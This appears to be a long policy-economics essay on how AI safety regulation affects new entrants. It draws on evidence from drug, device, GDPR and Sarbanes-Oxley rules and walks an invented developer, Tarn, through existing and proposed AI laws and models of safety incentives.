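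Two weeks after the paper appeared, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) responded that it lacked a control group and a key variable, and so probably overstated how many apps the law drove out. The law applied to the whole European market at once, and a before-and-after count can't separate its effect from other changes, such as Google clearing old or poor apps out of its store. A third of all apps could also disappear without most users noticing, because a few apps account for most use. The predicted loss of a third of the benefit to users comes from the new apps that developers never made, so it depends on the law having caused the fall in new apps.

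NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive, which was part of the law's purpose. Janßen and colleagues put no monetary value on this benefit, so they estimate the law's cost without showing whether the law was worthwhile.

The evidence on concentration concerns the outside vendors that most websites use for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. These vendors often collect visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors, which reduced data sharing as the law intended. But sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The increase came mostly from vendors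 that use personal data.

Under the GDPR, a website shares responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it has a reason to drop the ones it knows least about. Although no official had refused any vendor permission, *Privacy & market concentration*, an earlier draft by Johnson and Shriver (2020), found that sites were more likely to drop smaller vendors. Large vendors can better afford to comply, and MediaPost's *Fruit Of GDPR* adds that visitors are more likely to consent to a company whose name they know.

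The main doubt is how long the effect lasted. The 15% and 17% figures describe the first week, when site owners were nervous about fines, and MediaPost reports that the fall in data collection later shrank slightly. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* also describes the gain to Google and Facebook as short-term.

### Staying small to stay exempt

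Legislators often spare small companies by setting a size cut-off, as California did with $500 million in revenue, but companies may organize themselves to stay below it.

In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French companies have just under 50 employees, and no similar bulge appears in the United States. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) uses this pattern, in data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, to estimate that the laws impose a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor.

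Productive companies that should grow stay small under such a rule, so the economy loses output. An earlier version of the paper by Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at under 1% of national income if wages can fall and over 5% if they can't. Small companies gained because they could hire people who would otherwise have worked for larger ones. Workers, whom the rules were meant to protect, lost the most, and large companies lost somewhat less.

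The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about wages that can't be tested from the bulge alone. Some of the bulge may also reflect how companies count or report their staff, in which case the real loss would be smaller. The estimate leaves out the value of the safety committees and union representation, so it doesn't show whether workers were worse off overall.

The American evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission postponed section 404 for companies whose public float, the value of shares held by outsiders, was below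 $75 million.

Smaller companies had good reason to want the delay. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees as a share of revenue, by company size. For companies worth up to $75 million that filed the new reports, fees rose from 0.64% in 2003 to 1.14% in 2004. For companies worth over $1 billion, they rose from 0.07% to 0.13%. As a share of revenue, the increase was about eight times as large for the smallest companies.

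Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies deliberately stayed below the $75 million cut-off between 2003 and 2008 by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders, reducing the number of shares that outsiders held and announcing more bad news. Each of these steps shrinks a company or lowers its share price without improving its products.

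Filings by all reporting companies show modest bunching below $75 million, mostly from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The decline is surprising because Congress made the small companies' exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010, which should have strengthened the incentive to stay below the cut-off. Compliance may have become cheaper, or growing may have been worth more than the saving.

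The exemption also made published accounts less reliable. Congress's audit office reported in 2013 that exempt companies had corrected their published accounts more often than companies whose controls an auditor had to check. Small companies may keep less accurate accounts anyway, so the exemption may explain only part of the difference.

### Entrants that spend billions

The drug amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new product. By the earlier estimate, a developer that trains one model of 10^26 operations will have spent $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion on research and development compute. Complying with a safety rule would have to cost that developer $0.9 billion to $3.4 billion to have the same effect. The compliance estimates used so far run from $3 million to $20 million a year. Thomas's result for small companies therefore applies poorly to frontier developers unless safety testing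 becomes as expensive as clinical trials. It applies better to smaller developers near the EU's threshold of 10^25, for whom the same compliance cost is a far larger share of spending.

Delay is a bigger concern in AI than in medicine because AI moves faster. If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 2.4 times a year, it would rise about sevenfold over 27 months, the length of an FDA review in the late 1960s. It would rise by about 70% over the 7.2 extra months that device pioneers waited. A drug keeps its patent for years after approval and a device may sell for a decade, so Stern's 7% is a plausible cost of delay for them. If a frontier model earns most of its money in its first year, a 7.2-month wait could cost it more than half of its first-year earnings. For newcomers to AI, the length of a review will probably matter more than the amount of paperwork.

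The 1962 amendments lengthened the wait for drug approval by abolishing the deadline for a decision. A drug could no longer reach patients just because an official had run out of time, but the change also removed the pressure to decide.

### Few firms to measure

The device study compared 847 approvals and the app study covered 4.1 million apps, but the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to report under the 2023 executive order. If an average of three new frontier developers would appear over five years without a licensing law, at random intervals, then two or fewer would appear about 42% of the time by chance alone. If a law deterred one developer, nobody could tell its effect from chance. Economists may never produce an estimate for frontier AI as firm as the disputed ones for drugs.

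Each exclusion also matters more in frontier AI because there are so few companies. Losing an average app matters little, but if five companies sell frontier models and a regulator refuses to license a sixth, buyers lose a large part of the competition they might have had.

The French and American cut-offs suggest that revenue and spending tests would distort AI companies' behavior, though probably only mildly. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6% to 4% of it on compliance, roughly the burden that produced the bulge of French companies just below 50 employees. But holding revenue at $499 million would mean giving up growth, a much larger sacrifice than the one or two hires a French company forgoes by stopping at 49 employees, and investors would be unlikely to allow it for long. The developer would be more likely to move sales into the next calendar year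 or route them through a partner, which costs little.

Listed companies stayed under the $75 million cut-off partly by investing less. A $1 billion cut-off for spending on AI research would similarly encourage companies to do less research, since that is the surest way to stay under it. That would hold back a challenger, and it might also hold back dangerous capabilities.

The privacy law's lesson about customers largely applies to AI. A bank or hospital that builds on someone else's model needs assurance that the model is safe, and if a new law makes it nervous, it will probably buy from a developer its lawyers recognize. Small developers could therefore end up with fewer customers under a safety law, even if the law exempts them from every duty.

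### Dangers that fall on outsiders

Peltzman's case against the drug amendments rests on the idea that people who take a useless drug learn to stop buying it, so the waste doesn't last. He tracked the 16 drugs from before the amendments that the medical association rated ineffective or overpriced, and found that they lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year.

Catastrophic risk from AI doesn't correct itself in this way. A customer who uses a model to write software may be happy with it while somebody else uses it to design a pathogen. The people the pathogen kills are not customers and can't learn from experience which model to avoid. So what buyers will pay for a model doesn't reflect this danger, and Peltzman's method, which infers the value of drugs from what people buy, would assign zero benefit to preventing it.

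Suppose, using invented numbers, that licensing costs buyers $5 billion a year in better or cheaper AI that never appears, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Licensing pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least half a percentage point, since $5 billion is 0.5% of $1 trillion. None of the studies provides real figures for AI. But a cost that looked excessive for a rule against useless drugs could be worthwhile for a rule against disasters, if the rule works.

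The finding that lighter rules for medical devices can improve safety depends on injured patients being able to sue. When a device injures a few patients, the victims can be identified and the company can pay them. Lawsuits would be a weaker substitute for regulatory review in AI, because a developer couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

### No agreed test

A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or to a placebo or older treatment, then compares the results. Companies and officials can argue about details, but they agree on what counts as evidence. No test of a frontier model is accepted in this way. Testers can show that a model helped them write attack code, but if they fail to get that help, a cleverer user might still succeed. In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about how much danger a single technique posed, even though both could try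 it.

Without an agreed test, AI approval reviews would begin under the conditions that Stern found slowest. The pioneers she studied waited longer because nobody had settled what they should submit, and the 40% improvement came only when the FDA wrote this down. The likely pioneers in AI are the leading companies, so at first slow reviews would mostly burden them rather than the companies that follow. Followers would benefit if the authority published what it had learned, but if it kept the criteria confidential, the knowledge would stay with the companies that had been through a review.

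Published criteria could still put newcomers at a disadvantage. The authority might base them on the leaders' models, which run on the developers' own servers with filters and account checks. A newcomer that publishes its model's parameters would then have to argue for different evidence, and would in practice wait as long for approval as a pioneer.

The FDA was able to relax its requirements for established devices because doctors had used them for years and officials could see how often they failed. Frontier models change within months, so a regulator may not have a comparable record for one generation before the next arrives. It could relax scrutiny of older and weaker models, which have such a record, and that would help companies that are catching up. For frontier models, it would have to decide with far less evidence than the FDA had for any device it deregulated.

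## How one new developer would fare under each set of rules

Tarn is an invented company based in California. Its latest model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, cost $150 million, and is its first above 10^26. Over the past 36 months Tarn has earned $30 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI, with yearly spending of $300 million, $500 million and $700 million. Investors value it at over $1 billion. It sells access to its model in Europe and the United States and keeps the parameters on its own servers. At Denain and Wu's prices for the H800 chip, the training run would cost $240 million or more, so Tarn must have cheap access to newer chips.

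### What Tarn would owe

| Rule and status | Is Tarn covered? | What it would owe | Must it wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Yes, in the upper tier | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | No |
| California SB 53, in force | Yes, in the lightest tier | Basic facts about each model, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Exempt from the main duties | Little beyond incident reports | No |
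| June 2026 executive order, in force | Only if a classified test shows strong hacking ability | Nothing compulsory | No |
| Commerce Department letter, existing power | If officials choose | A license for foreign users | Yes, with no deadline |
| Biden's 2023 order, revoked | Yes | Reports on training, security and test results | No |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, reasonable care | No |
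| Senators' 2023 licensing framework | Probably | Registration and four safety programs | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Yes | Federal testing; code and parameters on request | It must take part but need not pass |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Yes, in the lowest tier | A report with each model, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| June 2026 House draft, since replaced | No | Nothing | No |
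| Anthropic's framework, proposed | No | Nothing | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | No | Nothing | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft, unpublished | Unclear | A duty of care, if covered | Perhaps |
| National AI Charter Act, outline only | Yes | A charter, fees, reserved board seats, quarterly certificates | Yes, from Congress, and again before a high-risk release |
| Hassabis's standards body, proposed | If its model scores high enough | Tests up to 30 days before release, and probably fees | Not at first, but later yes |

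No statute in force would make Tarn wait. Its heaviest duties come from the EU, which puts it in the same tier as OpenAI. The June 2026 House draft would have imposed binding duties only on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies it would have covered.

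Jayapal's charter is the only proposal that would treat Tarn more severely than a smaller rival because of its valuation. Tarn would need a vote in Congress. If the rule for Amazon applied to Tarn, it would also have to sell any data centers it owned. Jayapal confirmed on 1 December that Amazon would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

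Three other proposals are too vague for the table. *Certified Safe* would require Tarn to get authorization before any training run above a high threshold. The Sanders and Casar bill would probably halt Tarn's research until a new agency existed. Nobody has reported which companies Anthropic's later draft bill would cover.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table changes only one fact about Tarn and omits the rules whose results are the same in all three cases.

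| Rule | Revenue of $60 million | Model of 5 × 10^25 operations | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No change | No change | Same duties, but Tarn can't withdraw the model |
| State laws | No change | Not covered | No change |
| Biden's order | No change | Not covered | No change |
| SB 1047 | No change | Not covered | Possible liability for other people's modified copies |
| Risk Evaluation Act | No change | Not covered | No change |
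| FRONTIER Act | Moves up to the large tier | Not covered | Emergency orders don't bind strangers who hold copies |
| Commerce letter | No change | No change | Probably out of reach after release |
| National AI Charter Act | No change | No change | Hard to combine with a shutdown system that inspectors control |
| Standards body | No change | Depends on test scores | Tarn can't fix flaws after release |

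Doubling Tarn's revenue would change the outcome only under the FRONTIER Act. Tarn already exceeds the large tier's $1 billion spending threshold, so passing $50 million in revenue would move it into that tier. If the bill's first-year grace period had ended, Tarn would then have 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. At the earlier estimate of $3 million to $20 million a year, compliance would cost 15% to 100% of Tarn's average revenue but only 0.6% to 4% of its average spending. The U.S. House text applies the test on the first day of each month, looking back 36 months, so Tarn could temporarily delay the new duties by billing a large customer later.

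The smaller training run would put Tarn outside every American rule that depends on a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would cost about $38 million at Tarn's price per operation. The EU's rules would still cover the run because their threshold is lower. The run would also meet Anthropic's threshold, but Tarn fails Anthropic's other tests because it has never spent $1 billion in one year.

Publishing the parameters doesn't change whether any of the rules covers Tarn, but it makes several of them less useful. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind Tarn, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. If Tarn first sold access and published the parameters later, it would probably owe a second report, because releasing parameters can count as a "substantial modification" under the bill.

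### If Tarn's model were dangerous

Suppose Tarn's original model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and Tarn hadn't tested for that. California would not require Tarn to run the test. If Tarn's safety staff discovered the ability, California would not require Tarn to report it as an incident, because nobody had yet been hurt. The June House draft, Anthropic's framework and the AI Kill Switch Act would also leave the model unchecked, since none of them covers Tarn.

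The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend the model, but officials might never learn of a reason to use it. Only large developers would need a safety framework, and a developer's report on a new model would have to include its assessments of catastrophic risk only if it conducted them under such a framework. The duty to report incidents would cover theft of the parameters, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by the model and harm that has already happened, but not a dangerous ability that nobody has used. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but an official would be required to review only developers' reports.

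At the lowest tier, Tarn also has no duty to protect its parameters from theft. California's rules and the FRONTIER Act both handle security through the frameworks that larger developers must write. Tarn would have to report a theft, but an emergency order would then come too late to affect the stolen copy.

Under Biden's order, Tarn would have had no pathogen tests to report. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could find the danger but not block the release. SB 1047 would have relied on Tarn to judge the risk and on the attorney general to challenge that judgment. The EU would make Tarn test for biological risks and could then restrict the model, but only in Europe.

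The charter and the standards body's later, mandatory phase would each require someone outside Tarn to examine the model before release. The senators' framework required a license but no particular test result, so Tarn might have obtained a license anyway. If the dangerous model had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the EU, the charter, the standards body and perhaps the senators' license would still provide a check. The Commerce Department could also send a letter if it found out about the model. But the state laws, Biden's order, SB 1047, the Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it.

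### When safety demands on incumbents help entrants

Tarn gains from light duties only if heavier ones hold its rivals back. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models that advantage mathematically. In the model, an incumbent and an entrant each train a simple predictor and choose what share of their training data to label for performance and what share for safety. The two goals partly conflict, so labeling more data for safety lowers performance, and users choose the company whose predictor performs better.

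Each company also has a cap on how unsafe its product can be before its reputation suffers, and the incumbent's cap is stricter because the public and regulators watch it more closely. The question is how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance. If the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety cap, the answer is:

entrant's data = constant × (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

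L measures how unsafe a predictor would be if its developer trained it only for performance, τ is the limit on how unsafe the incumbent's predictor can be, and ν measures how fast error falls as data grows. Whenever τ is below L, an entrant needs only a finite amount of data to catch up, because even an incumbent with unlimited data must give up some performance for safety.

Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from research on language models. If a regulator tightened the incumbent's cap from 36% of L to 25%, the term in parentheses would grow by a quarter, and the entrant would need about 73% less data if the constant stayed the same. When the incumbent's data is finite, the entrant has an advantage only once the incumbent's dataset is large. In the middle range, the entrant needs about 68% more data each time the incumbent doubles its own. Beyond that range, the entrant's requirement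 stops growing.

The advantage shrinks quickly if the entrant has a safety cap too. Let D be the difference in how much performance the two companies would lose to their caps if both had unlimited data. Halving D multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 to 15, or more when D is very small. If the caps are equal, D is zero and no amount of data lets the entrant catch an incumbent with unlimited data. By this reasoning, Tarn loses its advantage in the EU, where it has the same duties as OpenAI, but keeps it in California.

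But the entrant gains by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety", and Tarn's unexamined pathogen model is the sort of case they mean. Their result is also about data, whereas Tarn's problem may be money. Their formal model leaves out compliance costs, licensing delays and refusals, and customers who prefer a developer they trust. Its result also depends on safety demands lowering performance. Publishing a safety framework doesn't lower performance unless the developer changes how it trains, so the formal model has little bearing on disclosure laws.

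### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Tarn's customers may build its model into products for hospitals or banks, where other rules apply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the company that adapts a model but not for the company that built it.

In the simplest version, a developer raises an AI model's safety from zero to a, at a cost of a². A specialist then raises it from a to b, at a cost of (b − a)². The finished product earns b, so safer products earn more. The companies bargain over how to share that income, but assuming an equal split simplifies the arithmetic.

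With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety whatever the developer has done, because adding more would cost it more than it would bring in. The developer also stops at 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can spend nothing on safety and earn 0.245, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.2401 and keeps a profit of 0.0049, just enough to stay in business. The product's safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

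A fall of 0.01 is small, but a weaker rule can do more harm. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer would earn 0.19 by doing nothing, slightly more than the 0.1875 it makes without a rule, so safety would drop by nearly a quarter. With a minimum below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as costs take this squared form, every split of the income that gives both companies a share has some minimum that backfires.

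Setting safety minimums for both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each company makes 0.25 and the product is twice as safe as without a rule. Neither would have invested that much alone, because neither could trust the other to follow. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation, a more charitable explanation than a wish to keep competitors out.

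Their result is a reason to doubt IBM's 2023 position that government should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. But the result depends on buyers paying for safety. Tarn's customers would pay for a model that makes fewer medical errors, and a weak hospital rule might lead Tarn to spend less on preventing them. They would not pay to stop a stranger from making a pathogen. If nobody pays for that kind of safety, the companies in this economic model invest nothing in it without a rule, so a weak rule cannot lower their investment.

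### What each design choice does

Tarn would meet a test based on valuation before one based on revenue, since investors may value a company at $1 billion before it has sold anything. An early trigger covers more of the dangerous models but burdens a company with no income. How a legislature combines its tests matters just as much. Tarn falls outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier because it meets only one of the two tests. If meeting either test were enough, as suggested earlier for California, Tarn would have to write a framework and hire an auditor. That would be a fairly cheap way to close the gap shown by the pathogen example.

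A trigger could also be set relative to the best current systems, so that it moves as they improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. It recommends a basic level of outside audit for all developers of such systems and a deeper one for the companies closest to the lead. This would cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but Tarn couldn't calculate before training whether its model would count.

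Waiting for permission costs Tarn more than the paperwork does, as it does for the newcomers discussed earlier. Tarn spends about $58 million a month at its latest rate, nearly three times the highest estimate of a year's compliance costs. Some of that money would pay for research it would have done anyway, so $58 million is an upper limit on the cost of a 30-day wait. The safety gain from requiring permission is clearest if Tarn plans to publish its model's parameters, since an emergency order can't recall them.

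If Tarn must wait for officials, a time limit would prevent the longest delays. Suppose a licensing office usually takes 30 days but takes a year over one application in ten. A year's delay would cost Tarn up to $700 million, almost half of what it has spent in three years, and investors would have to allow for that possibility. A 60-day limit would reduce the maximum cost to about $115 million. The effect on safety depends on what happens when the limit expires. Automatic approval would let through models that nobody had examined, although officials kept thalidomide off the American market under a rule of that kind. Time limits also help with emergency orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one.

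Flat fees can undo the benefit of a light rule, as the example of Hassabis's standards body showed. The FRONTIER Act would charge only large developers for its registration system but doesn't specify how to divide the cost among them. Fees proportional to spending would be easier on entrants, but a regulator that gets most of its money from a few leading companies may hesitate to act against them. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in developers paying their own auditors, and they want researchers to explore other ways to fund audits.

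Publicly funded testing avoids both problems. The June House draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Epoch AI's projection of models above 10^26 operations implies about 57 new ones a year until 2030. If the center spent its whole budget on testing them, it would have about $1.8 million per model, though it also has other work.

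Public testing would most help a company like Tarn, which would not have to test at all under the lightest tiers. The draft's federal testing program was voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a careless developer could decline. Compulsory testing at public expense would cost Tarn little money, but it could delay the company if the center had a queue. The draft's sponsors later split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

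Finally, the threshold has to be adjustable. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise it but not lower it. If the official raised it to 3 × 10^26 operations, Tarn would have no duties and the Secretary could no longer suspend its model. A power to lower the threshold would keep efficient new models covered but could impose duties on entrants in the middle of a project. The bill already requires 180 days' notice before an increase takes effect, and Congress could require the same for a cut. Tarn's training run would take about two to five months on a single cluster of the size in Biden's order, so a run that had already started would usually finish before the change.
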